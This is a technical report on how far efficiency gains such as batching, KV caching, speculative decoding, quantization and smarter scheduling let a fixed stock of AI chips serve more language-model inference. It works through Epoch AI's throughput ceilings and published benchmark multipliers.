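# How much more AI inference a fixed stock of chips can serve through efficiency

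## What it means to serve more from the same chips

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Large language models run on accelerators, chips built for AI calculation such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Their total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI.

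If that growth stopped, AI use could still grow for a while. The same chips can answer more requests if they sit idle less, process more requests at once, calculate with fewer bits, run smaller models or run better software. It is hard to tell from the literature how many more, because engineers report each gain as a multiplier over its own baseline. Multiplying these gains together soon gives figures that no fleet (all the accelerators one operator runs) could reach.

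### One request, start to finish

Suppose a user pastes in a long document and asks for a summary. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. The document might be 8,000 tokens long and the summary 1,000.

The chip first passes all 8,000 input tokens through the model in parallel, a stage called prefill. At every layer, it computes a key and a value for each token, which are sets of numbers the model uses to take that token into account when processing later ones. The chip keeps these in memory as the KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole document for each new token of the summary. Prefill ends with the first token of the summary. The chip then generates the other 999 one at a time in the decode stage, because each depends on the one before.

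Different parts of the chip limit the speed of the two stages. During prefill, the chip uses a model weight (one of the learned numbers that make up the model) for thousands of tokens each time it fetches that weight from memory, so speed depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. During decode, the chip has to fetch the weight again for each token of the reply, so speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, explains that the arithmetic units sit idle for much of decode.

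The usual remedy is batching: the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to many users' requests before moving on. Figures from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) show how well this works. They concern Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights fill 500 gigabytes, and each request of the size above adds about 0.28 gigabytes of KV cache. A batch of 100 requests therefore moves some 528 gigabytes per decode step, and a batch of 800 some 722. The larger batch yields eight times as many tokens per step, and the step takes about 37% longer. Throughput, the tokens per second that the rack delivers to all users together, rises nearly sixfold. Speed per user, the tokens per second that one person receives, falls by a little over a quarter. (This counts only the time for moving data; real racks lose time elsewhere too.)

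Once a batch is large enough, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck even in decode, and adding requests only slows everyone down. On smaller machines, memory runs out first. *PipeMax* (2026), which describes a serving system for commodity GPU servers, puts the KV cache for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each at about 133 gigabytes on the model Qwen3-32B, far more than one such GPU holds. The cache size per token depends heavily on the model's design. The 2024 model Llama-3.1-405B produces about 500 kilobytes per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026). Epoch AI's numbers for Kimi K2.6 imply roughly 35 kilobytes, partly because that model stores its keys and values in compressed form.

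On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to models from dozens of laboratories, accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of all tokens in November, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents are programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. Their average request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for accounts that behave like people. Input made up 99% of the agents' tokens, because an agent typically sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. The chip can keep the KV cache from the previous step and run prefill only on the new input, an operation that *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls append prefill.

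This makes the token an awkward unit for measuring how much a fleet serves. OpenRouter's customers pay on average nearly 8 times as much for an uncached input token, and 28 times as much for an output token, as they do for a cached input token. Prices can differ from the cost of serving a token, and these averages cover many models, but the gap is wide. If a fleet's traffic shifts toward agents, it will record more tokens per second even without any gain in efficiency, so a fair measurement has to hold the mix of requests constant.

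### The accounting identity

A simple product keeps the possible sources of gain apart:

**work served = number of chips × share of them assigned to inference × share of time busy × tokens per busy chip-second × useful work per token**

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 chips, 30% work on inference. Those chips are busy 60% of the time, and each generates 2,000 tokens per second while busy, so the fleet averages 360,000 tokens per second. If a typical task takes 3,000 tokens, the fleet finishes 120 tasks per second. With a model that reaches the same result in 2,000 tokens, it finishes 180 tasks per second on the same chips at the same token rate.

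A limit on chips fixes the first factor, but the other four can still change. The share of chips assigned to inference may have room to grow substantially. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If its chips were divided in the same proportion as its spending, which may not be the case, the company could more than triple this factor by giving up research and training. That would be a reallocation rather than an efficiency gain, so it needs to be counted separately.

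Increasing the share of time that chips are busy may offer less room for improvement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) counts compute as idle when it is off or out of use, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started work. Its example of a company's accounts has 7% of compute idle, though this figure is illustrative, not measured. A chip processing two requests at once counts as busy under this definition, even if it has room for two hundred. In the identity, its unused capacity appears as a low number of tokens per busy chip-second. "Utilization" can refer to either of these quantities, or to the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic that a program achieves, so a utilization figure is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which one it describes.

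### Four kinds of gain

Some methods change neither the model nor its output, though they may change how quickly the user gets an answer. They include larger batches, better scheduling, reuse of the KV cache and speculative decoding, in which a lightweight drafter proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. *The efficient frontier of LLM inference* (Kiely, 2026), written for the inference vendor Baseten, separates methods that raise throughput by slowing the service to each user, such as larger batches, from methods that can improve both. Any multiplier for batching therefore depends on how slow a service the operator is willing to offer, and a test with no minimum speed would show a larger gain. Epoch AI sets a minimum of 35 tokens per second per user, close to what it saw from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 in spot checks.

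Quantization changes the model slightly by storing the weights or the KV cache, or doing the arithmetic, in fewer bits. This reduces the amount of data to move and often speeds up calculation. The answers also change slightly, and testing is needed to tell whether they get worse.

A smaller model can also replace the large one. It may be distilled, meaning trained to imitate the large model, or it may be a newer model that is as good as an older, larger one. The last factor of the identity matters here because the small model may need more tokens to finish a task. If it runs at four times the token rate but needs twice as many tokens per task, the fleet can complete twice as many tasks in the same time.

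Newer chips account for part of the growth in inference capacity that Epoch AI reports, and it is easy to include their effect by mistake in comparisons of cost or speed over time. A fixed stock excludes them, so it can serve more only by running the same model more efficiently with the same output, altering the model slightly, or using a smaller model. A limit on the number of chips would still let an operator replace old chips with better ones, but a limit on total computing capacity or a halt to production would not. Even a one-for-one replacement can help less than the specifications suggest. In Epoch AI's figures, a rack of GB300 chips has 1.5 times the arithmetic throughput of a GB200 rack and about 1.5 times the memory, but the same memory bandwidth, which mostly limits decode speed.

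| Method | Factor it changes | Kind of gain | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling idle hours | Share of time busy | Same model, same output | Longer waits at peak times |
| Larger batches, better scheduling | Tokens per busy chip-second | Same model, same output | Speed per user |
| Reuse of the KV cache | Tokens per busy chip-second | Same model, same output | Memory |
| Speculative decoding | Tokens per busy chip-second | Same model, same output | Extra arithmetic |
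| Quantization | Tokens per busy chip-second | Model slightly altered | Some quality |
| Distillation, smaller models | Tokens per busy chip-second; useful work per token may fall | Smaller model | Quality on hard tasks |
| Newer chips | Tokens per busy chip-second | New hardware | Closed to a fixed stock |
| Moving chips from research to customers | Share assigned to inference | None (reallocation) | Slower research |

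### Why published multipliers do not multiply

The most common mistake in reading reported gains is to overlook the baseline. Suppose one serving program achieves a 4× gain over a server that handles requests one at a time, and a rival achieves 3× over the same server, both mainly through batching. An operator who already runs the first program gains nothing from the second, and the two gains can't be multiplied to get 12×.

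Gains also may not multiply when two methods relieve the same bottleneck. Epoch AI simplifies the time for a stage to whichever takes longer, moving the data or doing the arithmetic, because the chip can largely do both at once. If a decode step needs 8 milliseconds to move data and 3 for arithmetic, it takes 8 milliseconds. A method that halves the data cuts the step to 4 milliseconds, a 2× gain. A second method, which also gave 2× when its developers tested it alone, halves the data time again to 2 milliseconds, but the step still takes 3 because of the arithmetic. The combined gain is 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7×, rather than 4×, and a third halving would add nothing.

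The gains from batching and speculative decoding overlap because both use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decode. Epoch AI notes that speculative decoding raises throughput only while bandwidth is the limit, and that it lowers the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit. A lab that tests speculative decoding on small batches will therefore see a larger gain than an operator whose batches are already full.

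Speeding up one stage also leaves the other as slow as before. Suppose a chip spends 10 seconds on a set of requests, 5 on prefill and 5 on decode, and a new method makes decode three times as fast. Decode now takes 1.67 seconds and prefill still takes 5, so the total falls to 6.67 seconds, a gain of 1.5×. Even if decode took no time at all, the gain would be only 2×. In general, when a method speeds up a share *p* of the running time by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*), a rule known as Amdahl's law. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size but improves total throughput by only 1.6 to 2×. If the stages ran strictly one after the other, those totals would imply that decode had taken between 56 and 75% of the time, but this range is rough because operators overlap the two stages in practice.

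Gains in different factors of the identity multiply if each is measured with the other factors held constant. For example, an operator who raises the busy share from 50% to 75% and separately doubles the tokens per busy chip-second serves three times as many tokens. But packing scattered requests onto fewer chips both makes batches fuller and frees other chips for new work, so it is easy to count that one improvement twice, once in each factor.

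### Slack, and when a cap begins to hurt

Slack is what a fleet could serve with known methods, divided by current demand. A fleet that gets 100 requests per second and could handle 300 has a slack of 3. Methods already in use don't add to slack. Epoch AI thinks most major providers probably already use speculative decoding, and for those that do, its 1.6 to 2× gain is already part of what they serve now.

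A cap on chips hurts users only once demand exceeds what the stock can serve. Until then, operators can meet new demand by using slack, though this takes engineering work and may reduce speed or quality. After that, the cap is binding, meaning some demand goes unserved at current prices. How soon that happens depends on how much slack there is and how fast demand grows. Epoch AI estimates from rough proxies that demand grows about tenfold a year.

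Few people have proposed limiting the stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that two included caps on chip production. The first, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and let production continue under supervision, but would ban all new AI chips if monitoring failed. The second, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above agreed safety thresholds by controlling chips, clusters and supply chains. Both are meant to prevent the development of dangerous systems, and any shortage of inference would be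 a side effect.

Rules on how companies use their chips could instead increase the compute available to customers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest legally requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70%, to serve outside users. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a milder shift away from research on more capable models raises the customers' share from 19% to 51%, which provides 2.7 times as much compute for inference before any gain in chip efficiency.

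## What calculation says a chip can serve

A chip's specifications limit how much it can serve, however good the software. For a fixed model and a fixed mix of requests, better software could add at most the difference between that limit and what racks deliver today. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI calculated the limit for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 racks and compared it with benchmark runs. Their estimate appeared in a series that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls informal and opinionated. Some of the estimate's figures are inconsistent, but the formulas are simple enough to recompute.

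### The longer of two times

The rule that Epoch AI uses, in which the slower of arithmetic and data movement sets the time for a stage, can be written as:

time = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

Each weight that the model uses for a token costs one multiplication and one addition. Attention, the step in which the model relates a token to the earlier ones, costs more as the text gets longer:

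- weight operations per token = 2 × weights used per token
- attention operations per token = 2 × (key length + value length) × context length × attention heads × layers

Key length and value length are the number of values in each key and value vector. The bytes to move are:

- bytes of weights = number of weights × bytes per weight
- bytes of KV cache = numbers stored per token and layer × layers × bytes per number × context length × requests in the batch

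Kimi K2.6 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through a few specialized parts of the network, and it uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token. Different tokens need different parts, so the chips still have to read all the weights for a large batch. The weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the KV cache uses 8 bits per number. A GB200 rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or half as many 8-bit ones, and can move 576 terabytes per second.

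### One batch on one rack

For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, applying the weights during prefill takes 64 billion operations per token, or 512 trillion for the whole input. The rack does this in 0.71 milliseconds, and attention adds about 0.36 milliseconds. Epoch AI rounds the total to 1 millisecond per request, so a batch of 100 requests needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic. Moving the data for the same batch takes less than 1 millisecond, so arithmetic limits prefill.

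In decode, reading the weights 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds, and reading the KV cache adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request over the whole reply.

Epoch AI's article gives two values for the time that arithmetic takes in decode. The text gives 0.3 milliseconds per request "for each decoding step", while the formula for the complete cycle uses 0.5, which the article doesn't derive. Recomputing the time for all 1,000 tokens together gives 0.09 milliseconds for the weights and 0.19 for attention, so 0.3 is about right for the whole reply, not for each step.

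Attention takes the larger share here because of how Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache. Expanding the compressed keys and values at every step would waste work, so the chips calculate directly on the compressed form, which requires three to four times as many attention operations but moves far less data. Data movement still takes longer than arithmetic at every batch size, since 868 plus 0.5 per request always exceeds 0.3 per request.

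### Where larger batches stop helping

Prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic units idle, so operators run them together. In chunked prefill, the chips work through pieces of new users' inputs while they decode other users' replies. The time for a full cycle is then the larger of two totals, all the arithmetic or all the data movement. With Epoch AI's 0.5, a batch of *B* requests takes:

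cycle time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*)

The two sides are equal at *B* = 869. Throughput rises with each added request up to that point. Beyond it, arithmetic takes up the whole cycle, so throughput stays at 1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds, or about 667,000 per second, and adding requests only makes each one take longer. With the recomputed 0.3, the crossover moves to about 1,090 requests and the ceiling to about 770,000 tokens per second. The calculations below keep 0.5 to match the published crossover, so their ceiling is about 13% too low.

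At the crossover, a batch of 869 requests would take about 2,170 milliseconds if the stages ran one after the other, but 1,300 milliseconds if they overlapped, a gain of nearly 1.7×. The gain shrinks for much smaller or larger batches.

The crossover comes at fewer requests when inputs are longer. It equals the time to read the weights, 869 milliseconds, divided by the difference between each request's arithmetic time and its cache-reading time. That difference is 1 millisecond at 8,000 input tokens. At 25,000, Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 requests, which implies a difference of 6.7 milliseconds. The difference grows because the arithmetic for attention over the whole input increases with the square of its length. The simple formulas give a crossover of about 180 requests at 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI's lower figure probably comes from its more detailed version, in which attention overlaps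 less well with other work.

After adding speculative decoding and the more detailed treatment of attention, Epoch AI calculates a theoretical 610,000 output tokens per second per rack. Later in the article, it gives this figure as 640,000. The worldwide total of 36 billion tokens per second is based on the lower figure, with 27,000 GB200 racks at 610,000 each and 21,000 GB300 racks at 1.5 times that rate.

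### From the ceiling to real racks

No program reaches the speeds these formulas give. At the crossover, each of the 869 users would get about 770 tokens per second, many times what providers deliver. To correct for this, Epoch AI fitted three numbers to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 from InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K2.5 has the same core architecture as K2.6. Epoch AI predicted each run's wait for the first token and time per later token, and chose the values that brought the median errors closest to zero. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and each step has a fixed overhead of 5 milliseconds.

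The 30% looks low partly because the formulas have no term for the time chips spend sending data to each other, so that time shows up in the fit as lost bandwidth. The three numbers are also averages over different machines and setups, not measurements of any particular chip.

Together they lower the throughput of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Nearly all of that comes from the arithmetic efficiency, since 65% of 640,000 is 416,000. The low bandwidth efficiency hardly matters for very large batches but matters a great deal for small ones. Applying the three numbers to the cycle formula, without speculative decoding, shows how the gap closes:

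| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second, theory | Tokens per second, fitted | Theory ÷ fitted | Speed per user, fitted (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 12,000 | 8.8 | 124 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 93,000 | 7.2 | 107 |
| 4,500 | 667,000 | 292,000 | 2.3 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 667,000 | 356,000 | 1.9 | 36 |

The useful batch size is much larger than 870. With the fitted efficiencies, arithmetic takes longer than data movement only above about 4,500 requests, and throughput keeps rising slowly after that because more users share the fixed overhead. Each user's speed falls to Epoch AI's minimum of 35 tokens per second with about 10,000 requests in progress. If speculative decoding cuts the number of steps to a third, the last row rises to about 400,000, in line with the published figure.

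### How much perfect software could add

For a rack that already serves 400,000 tokens per second, flawless software could increase throughput by at most a factor of 1.6 without changing the model or its precision. If the rack started at 610,000, the factor would be 1.5, and the worldwide totals of 36 billion and 20 billion imply 1.8. The average benchmark run has much more room for improvement. Epoch AI found that its theoretical predictions were five times the experimental results on average, though the gap was smaller at high throughput.

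Software can't close all of the fivefold gap. Signals between chips take time however good the program is, and even large matrix multiplications rarely reach a chip's stated peak. Judging by the table, much of the gap also comes from small batches, and an operator closes that part by finding more simultaneous requests or accepting slower service.

A different weakness of the factor of 1.6 is that 400,000 is itself a prediction. Epoch AI notes that the largest runs available for this model used far fewer chips than a full rack. For the same request lengths, SemiAnalysis lists 8,980 tokens per second per GB200 chip when each user receives 64 tokens per second. Those can't all be output tokens, because the theoretical ceiling of 640,000 output tokens per second per rack is only 8,900 per chip. If the figure includes the eight input tokens that accompany each output token, each chip generates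 about 1,000 output tokens per second and a full rack would generate 72,000. That is a ninth of the ceiling and a quarter of what the fitted formulas give at about the same speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives an even lower figure, 4,594 tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second per user.

Speculative decoding may explain part of the shortfall, since SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists only standard decoding for this model on every chip as of July. Doubling the 72,000 to allow for it would still leave the rack at less than a quarter of the ceiling. So the 1.6× applies to a very well-run rack that may not exist yet, and the room for improvement over the best published runs is probably several times larger.

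A result from a different model supports the same conclusion. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's code optimizer, Maxwell, reached three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, on the same B200 chips. The test used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and requests from coding agents, so it doesn't check Epoch AI's number directly. But it shows that a standard serving program, even at its peak, can leave more than a factor of 1.6 in throughput unused.

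### Why long inputs use up so much capacity

Epoch AI's calibrated estimate is that all GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000-token inputs. Most of the drop comes from the arithmetic in prefill. The middle columns of the table below show the formulas' results for one request on a GB200 rack.

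| Input tokens | Weight arithmetic in prefill (ms) | Attention arithmetic in prefill (ms) | KV cache (GB) | Worldwide output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 11 | 91 | 4.5 | 500 million |

An input 16 times as long needs 16 times the weight arithmetic but 256 times the attention arithmetic. Strictly, a token attends only to what comes before it, which halves the figures in the attention column. The total arithmetic per request, including decode, grows 50-fold to 80-fold, depending on whether one applies that halving. The fortyfold fall in capacity is a little smaller, though Epoch AI rounds both capacity totals to one digit.

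Counting only output tokens also makes the fall look worse than it is. At 8,000 input tokens, the racks process nine tokens for each one they write, so 20 billion output tokens means 180 billion tokens in all. At 128,000 input tokens, they process 129 for each one they write, or about 65 billion in all. The total therefore falls by a factor of 2.8, and the rest of the fortyfold drop in output comes from the extra input processed for each token written. If the chips had to process every input from the beginning, a shift in traffic toward longer inputs could reduce the output of a fleet under a cap by far more than a 1.6× software gain would raise it.

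Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, which leaves out agents' reuse of the KV cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from real coding sessions, in which the cache already covers more than 95% of the input. The median request in the benchmark's first dataset has about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*).

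If the cache covers 95% of a 128,000-token input, the rack has to prefill only 6,400 new tokens. Arithmetic for the whole request, including decode, falls from about 105 milliseconds to about 8. Reading the KV cache during decode still takes about 8 milliseconds at full bandwidth. At the fitted efficiencies, it takes twice as long as the arithmetic, so bandwidth becomes the limit. The rack can then serve roughly three to six times as many requests as in the single-exchange estimate.

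That requires somewhere to keep the cache. At 4.5 gigabytes per session, a GB200 rack can hold the weights and about 2,900 sessions, including those waiting for a tool to finish. When the cache no longer fits, the chips have to process old text again. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius in which eight B300 chips served 512 agent sessions for eight hours per configuration. When the cache was kept only in the chips' memory, 60% of prefill work repeated earlier work. Moving the overflow to shared solid-state drives raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. An operator that can't get more chips could still buy drives, so the gain available for agents may be well above the 1.6× calculated for single exchanges.

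### One model and two kinds of chip

Kimi K2.6 was the strongest open model on Epoch AI's capability index when the estimate appeared, scoring 152. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 174. Developers of closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but Epoch AI infers from prices and guessed profit margins that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than GPT-5.5. A model that uses twice as many weights per token needs twice the weight arithmetic, so the worldwide totals would be lower for the largest closed models. The possible gain from software depends less on size, because the same efficiencies would apply to a larger model if its operators ran it equally well.

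The totals also cover only the GB200 and GB300, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in operations per second. Dividing 20 billion by 0.4 would overstate the world total. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips with a newer Epoch AI model that adds memory and the links between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' summary, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of the older H100 on agentic work but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. If the other 60% were all H100s, they would add only about 15% to the agentic capacity of the GB200s and GB300s. The true figure should be higher, since that 60% also includes newer chips.

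The links between chips affect capacity even within the same chip generation. In the same comparison, a GB300 in a group of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight. Someone who calculates a ceiling from arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth alone will miss this difference and attribute some of it to poor software.

### A model with the network in it

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts from the same maximum of two times but derives the delay between chips, which Epoch AI later fitted as a constant. In the simplest case, with one chip and short inputs, the best batch size is the one at which reading the weights takes exactly as long as using them:

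best batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

The model's size cancels out of the calculation. The specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* imply that a B200 running a 4-bit model that uses all its weights for every token should batch about 280 requests. Kimi K2.6 uses one weight in 31 per token, so each reading of the weights supports 31 times as many requests, and the same calculation for a GB200 rack gives nearly 10,000. Epoch AI's crossover of 870 is much lower because prefill uses most of the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle.

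Spreading a model over more chips divides the reading and the arithmetic among them, but the chips then have to exchange results several times per layer. Erdil approximates the delay for each token as:

delay = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√number of chips − 1)

Adding chips speeds up a reply until this delay grows faster than the reading time shrinks. For Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model with 80 layers and four exchanges per layer, the fastest arrangement under the formulas uses about 26 H100 chips. Each token then takes 1.6 milliseconds of reading and 2.6 milliseconds of delay, so a user gets at most 236 tokens per second. The fastest provider on such chips in 2024 delivered about 150, which is consistent with Erdil's finding that providers came within a factor of 2 of the limit. Under the formulas' assumptions, the 2.6-millisecond delay comes from physical limits, so part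 of Epoch AI's 5-millisecond overhead probably does too.

Serving each user faster also lowers throughput. In this version of Erdil's model, serving at the highest possible speed takes about three times as many chip-seconds per token as serving at the lowest possible cost, so an operator at the fast end could at most triple throughput by slowing down. The trade-off measured for Kimi K2.6 is much steeper. In SemiAnalysis' figures for the GB200, raising the speed per user from 64 to 141 tokens per second cuts throughput per chip from 8,980 to 733 tokens per second, a factor of 12. Erdil's threefold limit applies to a language model that uses all its weights for every token and needs only a few hundred requests to fill a batch. A mixture of experts needs thousands, and it loses most of its throughput when an operator keeps batches small for speed.

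## Experiments on batching and scheduling requests

The calculated ceilings assume that chips always have a full batch to work on. Real requests arrive at irregular times and end after an unpredictable number of tokens, so a serving program needs a scheduler to keep the batch full. Since 2022, engineers have developed several methods of doing this without changing the model. The earliest methods brought the largest gains, but the main open-source serving programs now include them, so most operators already have those gains.

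### Continuous batching

The simplest scheduler collects a batch of requests and runs it to the end. When a short reply finishes, its place stays empty until the longest reply finishes. In continuous batching, the scheduler removes finished replies after every decode step and gives their places to waiting requests.

Suppose a chip can process two requests at once, and requests A, B, C and D are waiting. Their replies will be 8, 2, 3 and 3 tokens long.

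| Decode steps | Fixed batches | Continuous batching |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A and B | A and B |
| 3–5 | A and an empty place | A and C |
| 6–8 | A and an empty place | A and D |
| 9–11 | C and D | Already finished |

Fixed batches need 11 steps for the 16 tokens, while continuous batching needs 8. A step takes about as long with one request as with two, because the chip spends most of each step reading the weights. Throughput therefore rises by a factor of 11 ÷ 8, or nearly 1.4. Request C also starts at step 3 instead of step 9.

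As long as requests are always waiting, the gain equals the average length of the longest reply in each fixed batch divided by the average length of all replies. It disappears if all replies are equally long, and it grows with batch size. If reply lengths followed an exponential distribution, a batch of 32 would gain about 4×. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual gain at 1.5 to 3×.

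Orca, a research system from 2022, introduced this kind of scheduling for large language models. Its developers reported up to 36.9 times the throughput of FasterTransformer, Nvidia's serving library at the time, on a model with 175 billion weights. That factor reflects shorter waits as well as fuller batches, because the developers compared the two systems at equal latency, and a request that has to wait for a whole batch to finish will miss a latency target even under light load. Refilling empty places can hardly explain so large a factor by itself.

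Current software has little of this waste left. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) sent 40 short requests to vLLM, first alone and then mixed with eight long ones. The long requests slowed the short ones by only 2 to 7% at the median, on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

### Paged memory, and how the baseline sets the multiplier

Memory limits how many requests continuous batching can run at once. Early systems stored each request's KV cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. Because the length of a reply isn't known in advance, they reserved enough for the longest one possible. For OPT-13B, a model from 2022, that meant 1.6 gigabytes per request. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that only 20 to 38% of the cache memory in such systems held data for actual tokens.

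Their program, vLLM, divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and puts them wherever memory is free. A table records where each request's blocks are, and the program adds a block only when a reply needs one. Looking up the blocks makes the attention calculation 20 to 26% slower, but far more requests fit into memory. With OPT-13B, vLLM processed 4.3 times as many requests at once as a version of Orca that reserved enough memory for the maximum length.

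Kwon and colleagues measured the effect on throughput with OPT models of 13 to 175 billion weights on A100 chips, using the lengths of real ChatGPT conversations. Orca wasn't publicly available, so they wrote their own versions of it. The table shows the request rate vLLM could sustain as a multiple of each baseline's rate at similar latency.

| Baseline | Batching | Memory reserved for a reply | Gain from vLLM |
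|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, with reply lengths known in advance | Continuous | Only what the reply will need | 1.7–2.7× |
| Orca, without that knowledge | Continuous | The maximum length | 2.7–8× |
| FasterTransformer | Fixed | The maximum length | Up to 22× |

vLLM's measured gains range from 1.7× to 22×, mainly because the baselines differ. The vLLM paper's headline figure is 2 to 4×. Multiplying that by Orca's 36.9× would imply that vLLM is 74 to 148 times as fast as FasterTransformer, which is several times the speedup measured in the direct comparison.

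More recent tests can produce even larger multipliers. On one H100, Verma measured 24 tokens per second from Qwen3-8B with one request at a time, 654 with a fixed batch of 32, and about 13,400 with vLLM. The fixed batch brought a gain of 27×, close to the 32× that would be possible if a batch of 32 ran as quickly as a single request. Switching to vLLM brought a further 20×, but this changed the whole serving program, so the gain includes larger batches and faster code as well as better scheduling. The combined gain is over 550×, but only for an operator who was serving one request at a time. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) warns of a related problem, that developers of two systems may both claim record throughput on workloads that share only the model family.

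Paging removes wasted memory, but it doesn't make the cache smaller. In Verma's test of Qwen3-14B on one H100, vLLM had room for about 245,000 tokens, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens but only seven of 32,768. Paging also helps less when memory isn't the bottleneck. In one of Kwon and colleagues' tests, short requests and ample memory let Orca run large batches too, which narrowed vLLM's advantage.

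### Chunked prefill

The example with four requests leaves out a drawback of refilling places immediately. Before C can join at step 3, the chip has to run prefill on C's prompt, and A receives no tokens in the meantime. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2024) reports that with long prompts, such pauses lasted several seconds in the version of vLLM it examined.

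The Sarathi-Serve scheduler limits how many tokens the chip processes per step. It first reserves one token for each reply in progress, then fills the rest of the step with part of a waiting prompt. With a limit of 512 tokens and 32 replies in progress, 480 tokens are left for the prompt. A 4,800-token prompt then takes ten steps, and all 32 users receive a token during each step.

The gain depends heavily on the latency limit. Agrawal and colleagues served Yi-34B on two A100s, again with ChatGPT conversations, and measured the highest load at which 99% of the gaps between tokens stayed under a limit. With a limit of 0.2 seconds, Sarathi-Serve handled up to 3.7 times as many requests as vLLM. With a limit of 1 second, it handled 1.65 times as many. vLLM's capacity was about the same with a maximum batch size of 32, 64 or 128 requests, because its pauses broke the limit before the larger batches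 could fill. The operator therefore couldn't use all the memory that paging had freed.

Small chunks can slow prefill. On Yi-34B, chunks of 512 tokens made it up to 25% slower, while chunks of 2,048 tokens added almost no time. The best setting differs between models. In Verma's tests at 16 requests per second, raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens cut the average wait for the first token from 103 to 72 milliseconds on Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 4.5 to 9.4 seconds on Qwen3-32B. An operator who copies a setting from another deployment may therefore lose part of the gain.

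### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Running the two stages on different chips also prevents the pauses. One group of chips processes the prompts and sends each finished KV cache over a fast link to a second group, which writes the replies. Each group can then use the batch size and the way of splitting the model across chips that suit its stage.

*DistServe* (2024) tested processing prompts and generating tokens on separate A100s, using OPT models of up to 175 billion weights. For the smallest model on chatbot requests, the first token had to arrive within 0.25 seconds and later tokens had to average at most 0.1 seconds each. At least 90% of requests had to meet both limits. Across the three model sizes, separation sustained 2.0 to 4.6 times the request rate of a version of vLLM that didn't yet chunk prompts. The researchers expected less benefit for work without latency limits, where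 chunked prefill can keep every chip busier.

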